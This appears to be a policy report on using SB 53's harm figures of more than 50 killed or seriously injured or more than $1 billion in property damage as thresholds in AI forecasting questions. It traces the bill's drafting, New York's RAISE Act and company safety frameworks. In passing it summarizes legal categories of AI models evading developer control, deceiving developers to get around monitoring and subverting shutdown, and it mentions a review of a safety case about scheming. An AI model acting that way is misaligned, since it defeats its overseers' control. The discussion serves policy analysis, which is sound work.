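# Using the Casualty and Damage Figures in AI Laws as Thresholds for Forecasting Questions

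## What does it mean to borrow a legal figure for a forecasting question?

A forecasting question, such as "Will X happen before January 1, 2030?", asks people to estimate the probability of a future event, usually by a deadline. Its resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether the answer is Yes or No. If the question is about a disaster caused by artificial intelligence, its author has to decide how large the disaster must be to count. Several AI laws and bills already define catastrophic harm with a figure, called a statutory threshold, which the author can copy instead of inventing one. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, sets its threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

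Forecasting questions appear on community forecasting sites, in prediction markets and in expert panels. On Metaculus, a community of forecasters submits probabilities, and the site's administrators later rule on the outcome. Manifold is a prediction market, where users bet on outcomes. Its *FAQ* explains that anyone can create a question and that the price of a share can be read as a probability. Expert panels put a fixed set of questions to chosen respondents. One of them is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey of AI experts, the general public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts).

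All of these venues need criteria that someone can apply years later without dispute. In its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, Metaculus recommends the Clairvoyance Test, which it credits to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant could look ahead and give a definite answer. "Will there be an AI catastrophe before 2030?" fails because a clairvoyant might see a hospital's AI system go wrong and nine patients die, and still not know whether to answer Yes. Metaculus also strongly discourages changes once a question has opened, so an author who picks a poor number will probably have to keep it.

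The word "catastrophe" has no fixed numerical threshold. In an expert study that MIT Sloan describes, catastrophic outcomes begin at more than one million deaths or more than $100 billion. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports a LEAP survey from May and June 2026, requires a global catastrophe to kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years, based on the population at the start of that period. That is over 800 million deaths, about 16 million times the 51 casualties that SB 53 requires. Forecasts differ with the threshold. The median expert on the panel gave a 62% probability to an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. For an AI-related catastrophe on the 10% scale by 2050, the median was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The phrase "experts' probability of an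 AI catastrophe" could refer to any of these forecasts.

### The SB 53 definition, piece by piece

SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk", and much of the law depends on that term. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the enacted text, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to harm above a certain size in a single incident while doing one of three listed things. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

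The size requirement can be met through either a casualty limb or a damage limb. The casualty limb requires death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, so the minimum is 51. A casualty here is a person killed or seriously injured, and both kinds go into the same count. Six dead and 45 seriously injured are enough, and so are 51 seriously injured with nobody dead. SB 53 doesn't define "serious injury", or the terms "bodily injury" and "serious physical injury" that it uses elsewhere, so anyone who borrows the casualty limb has to decide which injuries count as serious.

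The damage threshold requires more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. Property can be tangible or intangible, so stolen trade secrets could plausibly count alongside a burnt-out substation. Lost equity value does not count, so a $5 billion fall in the value of a company's shares after an accident would add nothing to the total. The text does not directly address hospital bills, lost wages or the income a business loses while its systems are down, so a careful question would have to specify whether they count. The words "more than" probably matter more for damage than for casualties, because damage estimates tend to be round numbers. An official estimate of exactly $1 billion would satisfy "at least $1 billion" but not the legal wording.

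An incident qualifies under SB 53 if it meets either the casualty threshold or the damage threshold, but the two can't be combined. An incident with 40 casualties and $900 million in damage meets neither, so it doesn't qualify. A forecasting question can combine them. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, which was open well before SB 53 became law, counts each death as $10 million of damage and sets its threshold at $1 billion in total. An incident with 40 deaths and $700 million in damage comes to $1.1 billion, so the question would resolve Yes, although neither figure alone would meet SB 53. An incident with 60 deaths and $100 million in damage comes to only $700 million, so the question would resolve No, although 60 deaths would meet the law's casualty threshold.

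SB 53 and the Manifold question both require the harm to come from a single incident. Without this requirement, thousands of unconnected frauds could together pass the $1 billion damage threshold. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, so AI would need to account for only about 5% of such losses to pass $1 billion in a year. The requirement limits the threshold to events people would recognise as disasters. But SB 53 does not define "incident" either, so malicious software that spreads through a thousand companies over three months could count as one incident or many.

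The last part of the definition concerns what the model was doing. The harm must arise from an incident in which a frontier model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
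- evades the control of its developer or user.

These conditions apply in addition to the harm figures. Wharton's *SB 53*, an explainer for businesses, instead lists them as alternatives to the figures. On that reading, a model's escape from control would be a catastrophic risk even if nobody could foresee any large harm. The law also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

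### From a risk to an event

Even an exact copy of this definition would not make a forecasting question, because it defines a risk and a question needs an event. A developer's model can pose a catastrophic risk for years without anyone getting hurt, so even a clairvoyant would have nothing to observe.

SB 53 also has a term for actual events, "critical safety incident", and developers must report each one to the state. One of the four kinds is harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk. That makes the term a natural choice for a question author, but the other three kinds have much lower bars. Two of them are unauthorized access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and loss of control of a model, if either results in death or bodily injury to even one person. The remaining kind requires no injury. It covers a model's use of deception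 against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. A question on whether any critical safety incident will occur would therefore sound like a question about catastrophe, but it could resolve Yes after an incident that injured one person or no one.

Even for the right kind of incident, whether a catastrophic risk has materialized doesn't always match whether harm exceeded the threshold. Suppose an attacker uses a frontier model to make a nerve agent that could have killed hundreds, and the release injures 30. The catastrophic risk has arguably materialized, but the harm is below the threshold. Or suppose 200 people die in a way no one could have foreseen. The harm is far above the threshold, but there was no "foreseeable" risk to materialize. A court might have to think hard about both cases, but a forecaster can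 avoid the problem if the question leaves out risk and asks only whether harm above the figure occurred.

### How much of the definition to take

Question writers can borrow from SB 53 to three degrees. The lightest is to take only the number and apply it to whatever the question already counts, as in "Will AI systems cause more than 50 deaths in 2029?" The LEAP question looks like this, wherever its figure came from. It uses the number 50, but it counts deaths, starts at 50 instead of 51, and sets a dollar amount a hundred times the law's.

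A fuller way to borrow the figure is to take its unit and single-incident rule along with the number. The question might read: "Before January 1, 2030, will a single incident to which an AI system materially contributed kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, not counting lost equity value?" This matches SB 53 on the size of the event, but the question writer still chooses the kind of AI system and the kind of failure.

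Finally, an author can take the whole definition, including the computing cutoff, the three kinds of conduct and the exclusions. This follows the law most closely, but the resulting question is very hard to resolve, because someone would have to establish how much computation went into the model, whether human oversight was "meaningful", and whether the same information was available elsewhere. Metaculus generally rejects questions that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, though it makes exceptions for important ones.

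The full definition also leaves out much of what forecasters worry about. Respondents to the LEAP survey most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure as routes to a major harm event. SB 53's list includes an autonomous cyberattack by a frontier model. It does not seem to include an error in running a power grid, which is not an attack, a crime or an escape from control. The Manifold question expressly includes the collapse of a building that an AI designed. If such a collapse killed 60 people, it would exceed the law's casualty figure but fall outside its definition.

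The numbers and their units raise enough problems by themselves, so from here on this report discusses only the two lighter degrees of borrowing: taking the number alone, and taking the number with its unit and single-incident rule.

### Casualties mistaken for deaths

It is easy to move from one of those two degrees to the other by accident, because people who shorten the definition tend to leave out part of what the figure counts. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on September 11, 2025, gives the threshold in its opening synopsis as "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage". The next page gives the definition correctly, with serious injury included. In July, when the draft figure was still 100, the committee's synopsis had "more than 100 deaths", again with the right wording a page later.

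Other summaries changed the wording in different ways. SecurityWeek reported the casualty threshold as more than 50 injuries or deaths, which drops "serious", and the damage threshold as at least $1 billion. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* gives the casualty threshold as death or injury of 50 or more people, which drops "serious" and also lowers the cutoff by one. The Wharton explainer keeps "serious" but also uses 50 or more. These changes are small, but when applied to three simple hypothetical incidents with property damage far below $1 billion, the statute and the three summaries each give a different set of answers.

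| Wording | 10 dead, 45 seriously injured | 50 dead, nobody else hurt | Nobody dead, 60 lightly injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as enacted | Yes | No | No |
| California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, synopsis | No | No | No |
| SecurityWeek | Yes | No | Yes |
| CalMatters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wharton | Yes | Yes | No |

The middle column will hardly ever matter, since few disasters stop at exactly 50 deaths. The other two could matter a good deal, because many attacks and accidents injure far more people than they kill. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, which is close to the sort of event SB 53 is meant to address, killed fewer than 20 people and sent thousands to hospital. It falls well short of a threshold of 50 deaths but meets a threshold of 50 injuries of any kind. Under the actual wording of SB 53, whether it counted would depend on how many of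 the injuries were serious.

A question writer who works from a summary can therefore end up with a question that cites California law but measures something else. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* has moderators check that a question's headline is neither broader nor narrower than its resolution criteria. A headline about "catastrophic harm as defined in SB 53" would not pass if the criteria counted only deaths. Including serious injury adds very little length, as the online summary *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* shows by correctly giving the casualty threshold as "death/serious injury to >50 people".

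## Where did the figures in AI laws come from?

The casualty figure in SB 53 was lowered from 100 people to 50 on July 17, 2025, less than eleven weeks before Newsom signed the bill. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed the year before, had no casualty figure, and its dollar figure was half the one in SB 53. Most of these changes are easy to date from the bill texts and committee analyses, but the reasons for them are much harder to find.

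| Date | Text | Casualty limb | Damage limb |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 20, 2024 | SB 1047, draft | "Mass casualties", from weapons only | At least $500 million, from cyberattacks or autonomous crimes |
| August 29, 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million, except from weapons |
| March 27, 2025 | SB 53, draft | More than 100 people | More than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" |
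| June 2025 | RAISE Act as passed | 100 people or more | At least $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" |
| July 17, 2025 | SB 53, draft | More than 50 people | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property |
| September 5, 2025 | SB 53, final text | More than 50 people | The same, not counting lost equity value |
| March 2026 | RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 people | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property |

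### SB 1047: casualties without a number

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both California bills. In his March 20, 2024 draft of SB 1047, casualties mattered only when they came from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The draft also covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and autonomous conduct by a model that would be criminal in a human. Both had to cause at least $500 million in damage, according to *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for a hearing that April. A cyberattack on a hospital network that killed 300 patients but broke very little equipment would have had to qualify under a catch-all for threats of comparable severity.

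The drafters had closed that gap by the end of August, when both houses passed the bill. In the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), cyberattacks and autonomous crimes qualify if they cause either mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The weapons provision still has no dollar alternative, so a radiological device that made a port unusable but hurt nobody could have qualified only under the catch-all. The bill defines fifteen terms, but not "mass casualties". A question author in 2024 could have copied the damage threshold, which would have risen with California's consumer prices from 2026, but would have had to set their own casualty threshold.

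The bill's findings mention weapons of mass destruction and cyber-offensive capabilities, but they don't explain why the threshold is $500 million. In the long passages of Newsom's veto message that Assembly staff later quoted, he objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost and that it lacked an empirical basis, but he did not mention the harm figures. Those passages therefore don't show whether Wiener doubled the dollar figure in his next bill to satisfy the governor.

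### SB 53: from 100 people to 50

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. By March 27 the bill had figures for both casualties and damage, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) gives as more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property". The bill called this a "critical risk". The term had a fairly narrow use, which was to help determine which warnings an employee of an AI developer could take to the authorities without fear of retaliation.

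By July 8, an expert working group that Newsom had convened after the veto had published its report, and Wiener had greatly expanded the bill by requiring the largest developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents. The bill now used the term "catastrophic risk". Its figures were the same as in March, but much more of the bill depended on them.

The harms that the figures applied to also changed between drafts. The March draft's definition, as the Senate committee summarized it, did not require the harm to come from a single incident. The July 8 draft required it to arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and by September 5 only "a single incident" remained. A fraud scheme that took $2 billion from thousands of victims over a year would arguably have met the July wording but might well not meet the final wording.

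The change from 100 to 50 appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the staff analysis for a hearing on July 16. The analysis lists the amendments that Wiener had agreed to. The sentence that changes 100 to 50 also replaces damage to "rights in money or property" with damage to, or loss of, property. The analysis lists these amendments under the heading "Clarifying amendments" and describes them as clarifying, technical and cleanup changes.

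That is an odd description for halving the number of casualties. Thirteen pages earlier in the same analysis, the staff praise the figures of 100 people and $1 billion as a "high threshold" that captures only the most dire situations. The staff do explain several other numbers in the amendments. They say that a new revenue cutoff of $100 million came from a proposal by the AI company Anthropic, and that mandatory audits are delayed until 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. But there seems to be no published reason for the figure of 50. Wiener did not give one when he accepted the amendments at the start of the hearing, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a log of the bill's progress, dates the amended text to the next day.

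Industry pressure can't easily explain the change, because a lower casualty figure broadens the definition. At the July hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce asked for a simpler and narrower definition of catastrophic risk. Many of the later amendments did narrow the bill. They removed the audits, raised the revenue cutoff to $500 million, and stopped counting lost equity value as damage. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for September 11 lists these amendments as answers to the opposition's concerns. The equity exclusion is the only change to SB 53's harm threshold whose motive appears in these documents.

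According to CalMatters' transcript of the September hearing, Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, told the committee that the latest amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other stakeholders. The 50 had already been in the bill for seven weeks by then, so his testimony doesn't show that the figure was a bargain with the governor. The negotiators left it unchanged, which suggests that they found it acceptable but is little evidence of who wanted it.

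The September analysis gives the new wording for damage in its list of definitions, but its commentary, fifteen pages later, still has "rights in money or property". Anyone who copied the damage definition from the commentary would use wording that the bill had already dropped.

### New York adopts California's figures

The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, used the term "critical harm", which required 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property". That last phrase is unusual enough to suggest that the drafters in New York and California shared a source, or that one state copied the other. California's July analysis contains a comparison of the two bills but no mention of a common origin. The comparison covers their similar definitions of risk and, at greater length, their deadlines for reporting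 incidents, which were 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California.

At that point the two casualty thresholds differed by one person, with New York's at 100 and California's at 101. A day later California's dropped to 51. The gap lasted about eight months, until New York's amendment adopting California's figures became law in March 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, presenting it as building on California's framework to give the two states a common benchmark. Her reason applies to the law as a whole and would have worked just as well for any other number California had chosen.

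The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, defines "loss of control" without a minimum number of victims or a dollar amount. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, quote the definition, which describes ways a system might behave, such as subverting shutdown mechanisms or pursuing goals its designers did not intend. A forecasting question that used this definition would need a figure from somewhere else.

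### Did the figures have a model?

US government documents used $1 billion as the cutoff for a serious cyberattack long before SB 53. In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and other agencies drew up a list of events that could test the whole country, from natural disasters to terrorism, and set cutoffs for how severe an event had to be to be included. According to DHS's *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2011), the agencies set the cutoffs using subject-matter experts and available data, with economic losses as the measure for some kinds of event and deaths, injuries or illnesses for others. For a cyberattack on data, the cutoff was $1 billion in economic losses. The same figure appears in a working draft of a later edition, the *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015).

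The assessment's cutoffs resemble SB 53's only loosely. Economic losses are probably a broader category than SB 53's property damage. The assessment also has different cutoffs for different kinds of event, whereas SB 53 applies one pair of figures to nerve agents, cyberattacks and models that escape control. And if Wiener's staff had taken $1 billion from the assessment, it would be strange that they used $500 million in 2024, when the assessment was already 13 years old.

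People who work on AI policy know the assessment. Stix and colleagues use its economic threshold to separate minor "deviations" by AI systems from a more serious category they call bounded loss of control. But they wrote after California enacted SB 53, so their use of the threshold isn't evidence of where the law's figure came from. They mention SB 53 and the assessment in the same summary but don't connect the two figures.

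None of this is evidence that one source took its figure from another. People choose a billion when they want a round sum that sounds like a disaster, and the older Manifold question on AI losses used it too.

### Are the figures arbitrary?

At least one opponent of SB 53, the tech industry association Chamber of Progress, called a $100 million cutoff for the cost of training a model arbitrary. That cutoff came from an earlier draft of the bill. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a floor analysis of the September 2 draft, quotes the association's letter. In it, the association also complains that the definition of catastrophic risk lacks "clear and objective thresholds", but doesn't mention the 50 people or the $1 billion.

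Someone could make the same charge against the harm figures. It might mean that no calculation lies behind them or that there is no good reason to use them. A number can be worth using even if no calculation produced it, though people tend to confuse the two claims.

On the calculation, the critic is probably right. The published reasons for the bill's other numbers make the silence about 50 more noticeable, and the two limbs don't fit together as they would if someone had worked them out. Suppose the drafters wanted the limbs to be about equally bad. The March 2025 draft then valued a casualty at roughly $10 million:

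$1 billion ÷ 100 people = $10 million per person

The original figures of 100 casualties and $1 billion imply $10 million per casualty, which is the value the Manifold question assigns to a death, so they look like figures someone could have calculated. When the casualty figure fell to 50 and the damage figure stayed at $1 billion, the implied value doubled to $20 million. Keeping it at $10 million would have meant cutting the damage figure to $500 million, as in SB 1047. The two figures don't have to be equivalent, since legislators may care more about injuries than about money. SB 53 also counts a serious injury the same as a death, which further complicates the comparison. The committee analyses show no sign that anyone did this calculation.

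DHS's cutoffs are slightly better documented, since the department described how it arrived at them, but it relied on "subject matter expertise" rather than a formula. A question author who rejects every number without a derivation will have few left to choose from, and any number the author makes up will also lack one.

The best reason to use 50 is that other people already do. Nobody derived 18 as the age at which adulthood begins, but a survey of adults is easier to compare with other surveys if it starts at 18. The economist Thomas Schelling called this sort of solution a focal point. People who want to match each other's choices pick the option they expect the others to pick, and it hardly matters how that option became prominent. A figure in a statute is prominent and easy to look up, and nobody can accuse a forecaster of picking it to get a convenient answer.

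New York's amendment is some evidence that a figure can work as a focal point. The state replaced its own figure of 100 with California's 50, though nobody seems to have shown that 50 was better. The evidence is fairly weak, because New York adopted much of California's framework at the same time and may have taken the number simply as part of it. Forecasters don't have to follow either state, and a focal point that only legislators use doesn't help them.

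A more serious objection is that a forecasting question needs a precise number and the law doesn't. SB 53 uses its figures to describe the risks that developers must plan for. A company preparing for a biological attack will write much the same plan whether the definition starts at 51 casualties or 101. In September, Assemblymember Diane Dixon asked Wiener what the worst scenarios were. He mentioned weapons, the banking system and the electric grid, and then a chatbot that encourages a child towards suicide, which he called catastrophic for the family but perhaps outside the bill's definitions. The figures have to separate a single death from an attack on the grid, and a threshold of 40 or 200 casualties would also do that.

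This may be why a change from 100 to 50 could pass as cleanup. It made little difference to the people drafting the law. In a forecasting question, however, an accident with 70 casualties would resolve the question Yes with a threshold of 50 and No with a threshold of 100. The drafters did not need to ask whether 50 was a good threshold for that purpose, so their choice is not evidence either way. A question writer who borrows the figure should expect only that other people will recognise it.

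The coordination argument also depends on the number staying the same. The July amendment shows how quickly it can change while a bill is in committee. It has been harder to change since the bill became law. SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend updates every year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "catastrophic risk". The harm figures will probably last longer than the law's other numbers, partly because nobody is assigned to check whether they make sense.

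## Does matching the law make a forecast more useful to policymakers?

A recognisable number is a modest benefit. There is a more ambitious argument for the legal figure, which is that it makes a forecast useful to the people who have to act on it. It goes roughly like this:

1. Officials and companies already have duties that depend on the figure.
2. A forecast at that figure is relevant to those duties.
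3. So they can use the forecast as it stands, whereas someone would first have to translate a forecast at 1,000 deaths or $100 million.

The duties certainly exist. It is much less clear that a forecast is relevant to them.

### The duties in SB 53

According to the text in AGORA, large developers must publish a framework that describes how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and what they do about it. They must review the framework at least once a year and publish any materially changed version within 30 days, with a justification. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their assessments of its catastrophic risks, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a separate summary of risks from internal use of their models, normally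 every three months.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office reviews the reports and, starting on January 1, 2027, must produce an anonymised annual summary for the legislature and the governor.

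The frameworks and risk assessments depend on the harm figures. A company whose models could at worst help with a $10 million theft would have no catastrophic risk to write about. The incident reports depend on the figures much less, because most kinds of critical safety incident have a lower threshold. The yearly summary could include a dozen incidents, none of them close to 50 casualties.

### Who else uses the figures

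OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) released on May 28 to explain how it meets Californian and European rules, adopts part of SB 53's threshold. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. This leaves out serious injury, as the California Assembly's synopsis did. The omission may not matter legally, since OpenAI presents this as only part of its definition and adopts the law's own elsewhere in the document. But a forecaster who took the casualty figure from OpenAI's wording would write a question that counts only deaths.

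In a June policy proposal written mainly for the US federal government, Anthropic (2026) recommends defining catastrophic risk in line with California's SB 53, and it keeps the 15-day deadline for incident reports. The proposed definition refers only to "significant death, injury, or damage", with no numbers, and the recommendation to follow SB 53's definition is in a footnote. If Congress followed the footnote, California's figures would apply nationally, and many more officials would recognise them.

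People have also looked to the statutes for a harm threshold without being legally required to. Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use) for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, arguing that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers examined the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) and found that it did not define "severe harm". DeepMind had left the threshold open in another paper, saying that society should decide it. The reviewers replied that, without a consensus in society, the company still had to specify the scale of harm it meant.

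The reviewers consulted New York's RAISE Act, which sets thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, and a scale from the UK's National Protective Security Authority. The British scale defines severe harm as billions of pounds of economic impact, 101 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties, which it lists separately from deaths. The reviewers settled on more than $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They kept the Act's dollar amount but rejected its number of people, so their choice is weak support for the idea that 50 is a number people would naturally agree on.

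They also counted economic losses instead of property damage. One of their examples of severe harm is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. That is well above their threshold, but if most of the cost was lost business, it is unclear whether it would count under SB 53. Their other main example, a trading firm's software error in 2012, cost a little over $460 million, less than half their threshold.

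OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its main safety policy, uses a far higher bar than any of these. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it chose a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also address many smaller harms.

| Source | People | Money |
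|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property |
| OpenAI, compliance document | More than 50 deaths | More than $1 billion in property damage or losses |
| Reviewers of DeepMind's safety case | More than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties | More than $1 billion in economic impact |
| OpenAI, main safety policy | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |

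Even if "thousands" means only 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" only $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is 40 times the law's casualty figure and 200 times its damage figure. The threshold may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was revising the policy. OpenAI was still applying the policy on September 1, when its *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had reached "Critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity.

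OpenAI therefore works with two definitions of very bad harm, and its compliance document warns that they may differ. Anthropic similarly has one framework for complying with SB 53 and a separate voluntary policy that can go beyond the law or differ from it. A forecast that matches the statute will match a company's compliance document, but it may not match the policy the company uses for its most serious risks.

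The harm figures also seem to have little effect on where OpenAI sets its capability levels. Both of its documents describe the top level of cyber capability in nearly the same words, as a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. If the choice between $1 billion and hundreds of billions shaped these levels, the two descriptions would probably differ.

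### Would a forecast change anyone's duties?

No duty in SB 53 depends on the probability that harm will exceed the threshold. A company must publish a framework if it is large, publish a risk assessment when it releases a model, and file an incident report after an incident. If forecasters raised their estimate of the chance of a $1 billion AI disaster from 2% to 40%, these documents would still be due on the same dates.

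A defender of the argument could point to the phrase "foreseeable and material risk". The phrase doesn't specify a probability, but a published forecast of 40% would make it harder for a developer to claim that nobody could have foreseen the harm. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. A company that called the risk negligible might struggle to qualify for that exception if most forecasters disagreed.

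These are probably the best legal uses for such a forecast, but it would still have to be converted first. The law concerns the risk from a particular developer's models, while a public forecast usually covers every AI system in the world. Nearly all of the risk in a 40% forecast could come from one careless company, or from models too small for the law to cover. Using the forecast against a particular developer would require working out that developer's share of the risk, which seems harder than converting a forecast at 1,000 deaths into one at 50.

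Probability has a clearer role in OpenAI's compliance process. The company estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and considers both when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Its listed sources include external research and consultation with experts. Either could supply a forecast, though the list does not mention forecasts. But the levels that OpenAI checks before release describe what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. For those checks, a forecast of when models will reach that level would probably be more useful than a forecast of how many people AI will have harmed by 2030.

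One option in Anthropic's proposal would come close to giving a probability legal force. It would let a government agency seek fines, or stop a developer from releasing further models, if a risk assessment or an independent evaluation found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" despite the safeguards in place. Whether the risk was 0.1% or 10% would then matter a great deal. But the proposal doesn't define "significant", and the finding would concern a single developer's models. One of the suggested protections against overreach would also bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk, so a public forecast could matter only by influencing the developer or the evaluator.

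### Decisions about larger and smaller harms

Officials also make decisions unrelated to SB 53, and the right thresholds for those may be very different. Anthropic has proposed that governments invest in disease surveillance, stockpiles and hardened infrastructure, which take years to build. An official choosing the size of a stockpile needs to know the chance of a million infections, and the chance of more than 50 casualties is of little help in estimating that. But for a legislator worried about chatbots and teenage suicide, a threshold of 50 is far too high.

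A simple example shows how much a single threshold can hide. Suppose there are two possible worlds, and in both of them forecasters correctly give a 10% chance to an AI incident with more than $1 billion in damage. In the milder world, any such incident costs $1.5 billion. In the harsher one, nine out of ten cost $1.5 billion and the tenth costs $500 billion. The expected losses are:

Milder world: 10% × $1.5 billion = $150 million

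Harsher world: (9% × $1.5 billion) + (1% × $500 billion) = about $5.1 billion

The forecast at the legal figure is 10% in both worlds, but the expected loss is about 34 times higher in the harsher one. An official setting a budget would want to know which world applies.

### Measuring how much a question is worth

Researchers can compare thresholds by their value of information, which is how much a person expects to learn about something they care about from the answer to a more limited question. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used this measure in *Conditional Trees*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, to rate how much questions about AI would help people judge whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 24 people, mostly AI experts, about events that would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions.

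Call the outcome U and the event in the forecasting question C. A forecaster gives three probabilities: P(U), P(C), and P(U|C), which is the probability of U if C happens. Together these fix P(U|not C), the probability of U if C doesn't happen. The value of information is then

VOI = P(C) × D[P(U|C), P(U)] + P(not C) × D[P(U|not C), P(U)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability q is from an old one p:

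D[q, p] = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The study divides the result by its largest possible value, which is what the forecaster would gain from learning for certain whether U will happen. This gives the share of the forecaster's uncertainty about U that the answer to C would remove, on average.

A question scores well if its answer is uncertain and would change the forecaster's mind, though a large enough change can make up for a low probability. One superforecaster saw only a 0.5% chance that AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of things like voting or their bank accounts by 2030, but if it happened, their estimate of the probability of extinction would rise from 0.1% to 10%. The formula gives this question a score of 25%, which is very high by the study's standards. The score is also unreliable, because the same person's quick answers to the same question in an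 earlier survey produced a score of 1.8%.

The highest average score among superforecasters, 6.34%, went to a question about whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 and the world would then fail to respond adequately. Only seven people rated that question, and one of them accounts for most of the score. No popular question from a forecasting site scored above 0.28%. Among questions about events up to 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times as high on average as the popular ones. McCaslin and colleagues warn readers not to put much weight on the ratings because so few people took part.

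The study's method is probably more instructive than its scores. When an answer looked too close to certain, the question writers moved the threshold or removed a condition. Borrowing a number from a statute instead fixes the threshold before anyone has asked how likely the event is. Well before California's bill existed, one of the interviewed experts suggested a question about an accident causing more than 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in economic damage, but the study's main ratings don't include it.

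It isn't hard to see how a $1 billion question could do badly. Suppose an official wants to know whether AI will cause a disaster with more than a million deaths by 2050, and currently gives it a 2% chance. The official considers two questions about the most damaging AI incident before 2035, one with a threshold of $1 billion and the other with a threshold of $100 billion. All the numbers here are invented:

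| Threshold | Chance of Yes | Official's 2% becomes, after Yes | After No | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 90% | 2.1% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| $100 billion | 20% | 6% | 1% | 8% |

The question with the higher threshold is almost 30 times as informative, mainly because the official already expects the $1 billion incident and would learn very little from it. If the official gave that incident only a 20% chance, and would react to it as strongly as to the larger one, the question about it would also score 8%. So the legal figure can be informative, particularly with a short deadline. It may not be informative with a distant deadline, because the LEAP panel's median expert already gives a 62% chance to an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the chance should be higher with the law's lower dollar figure.

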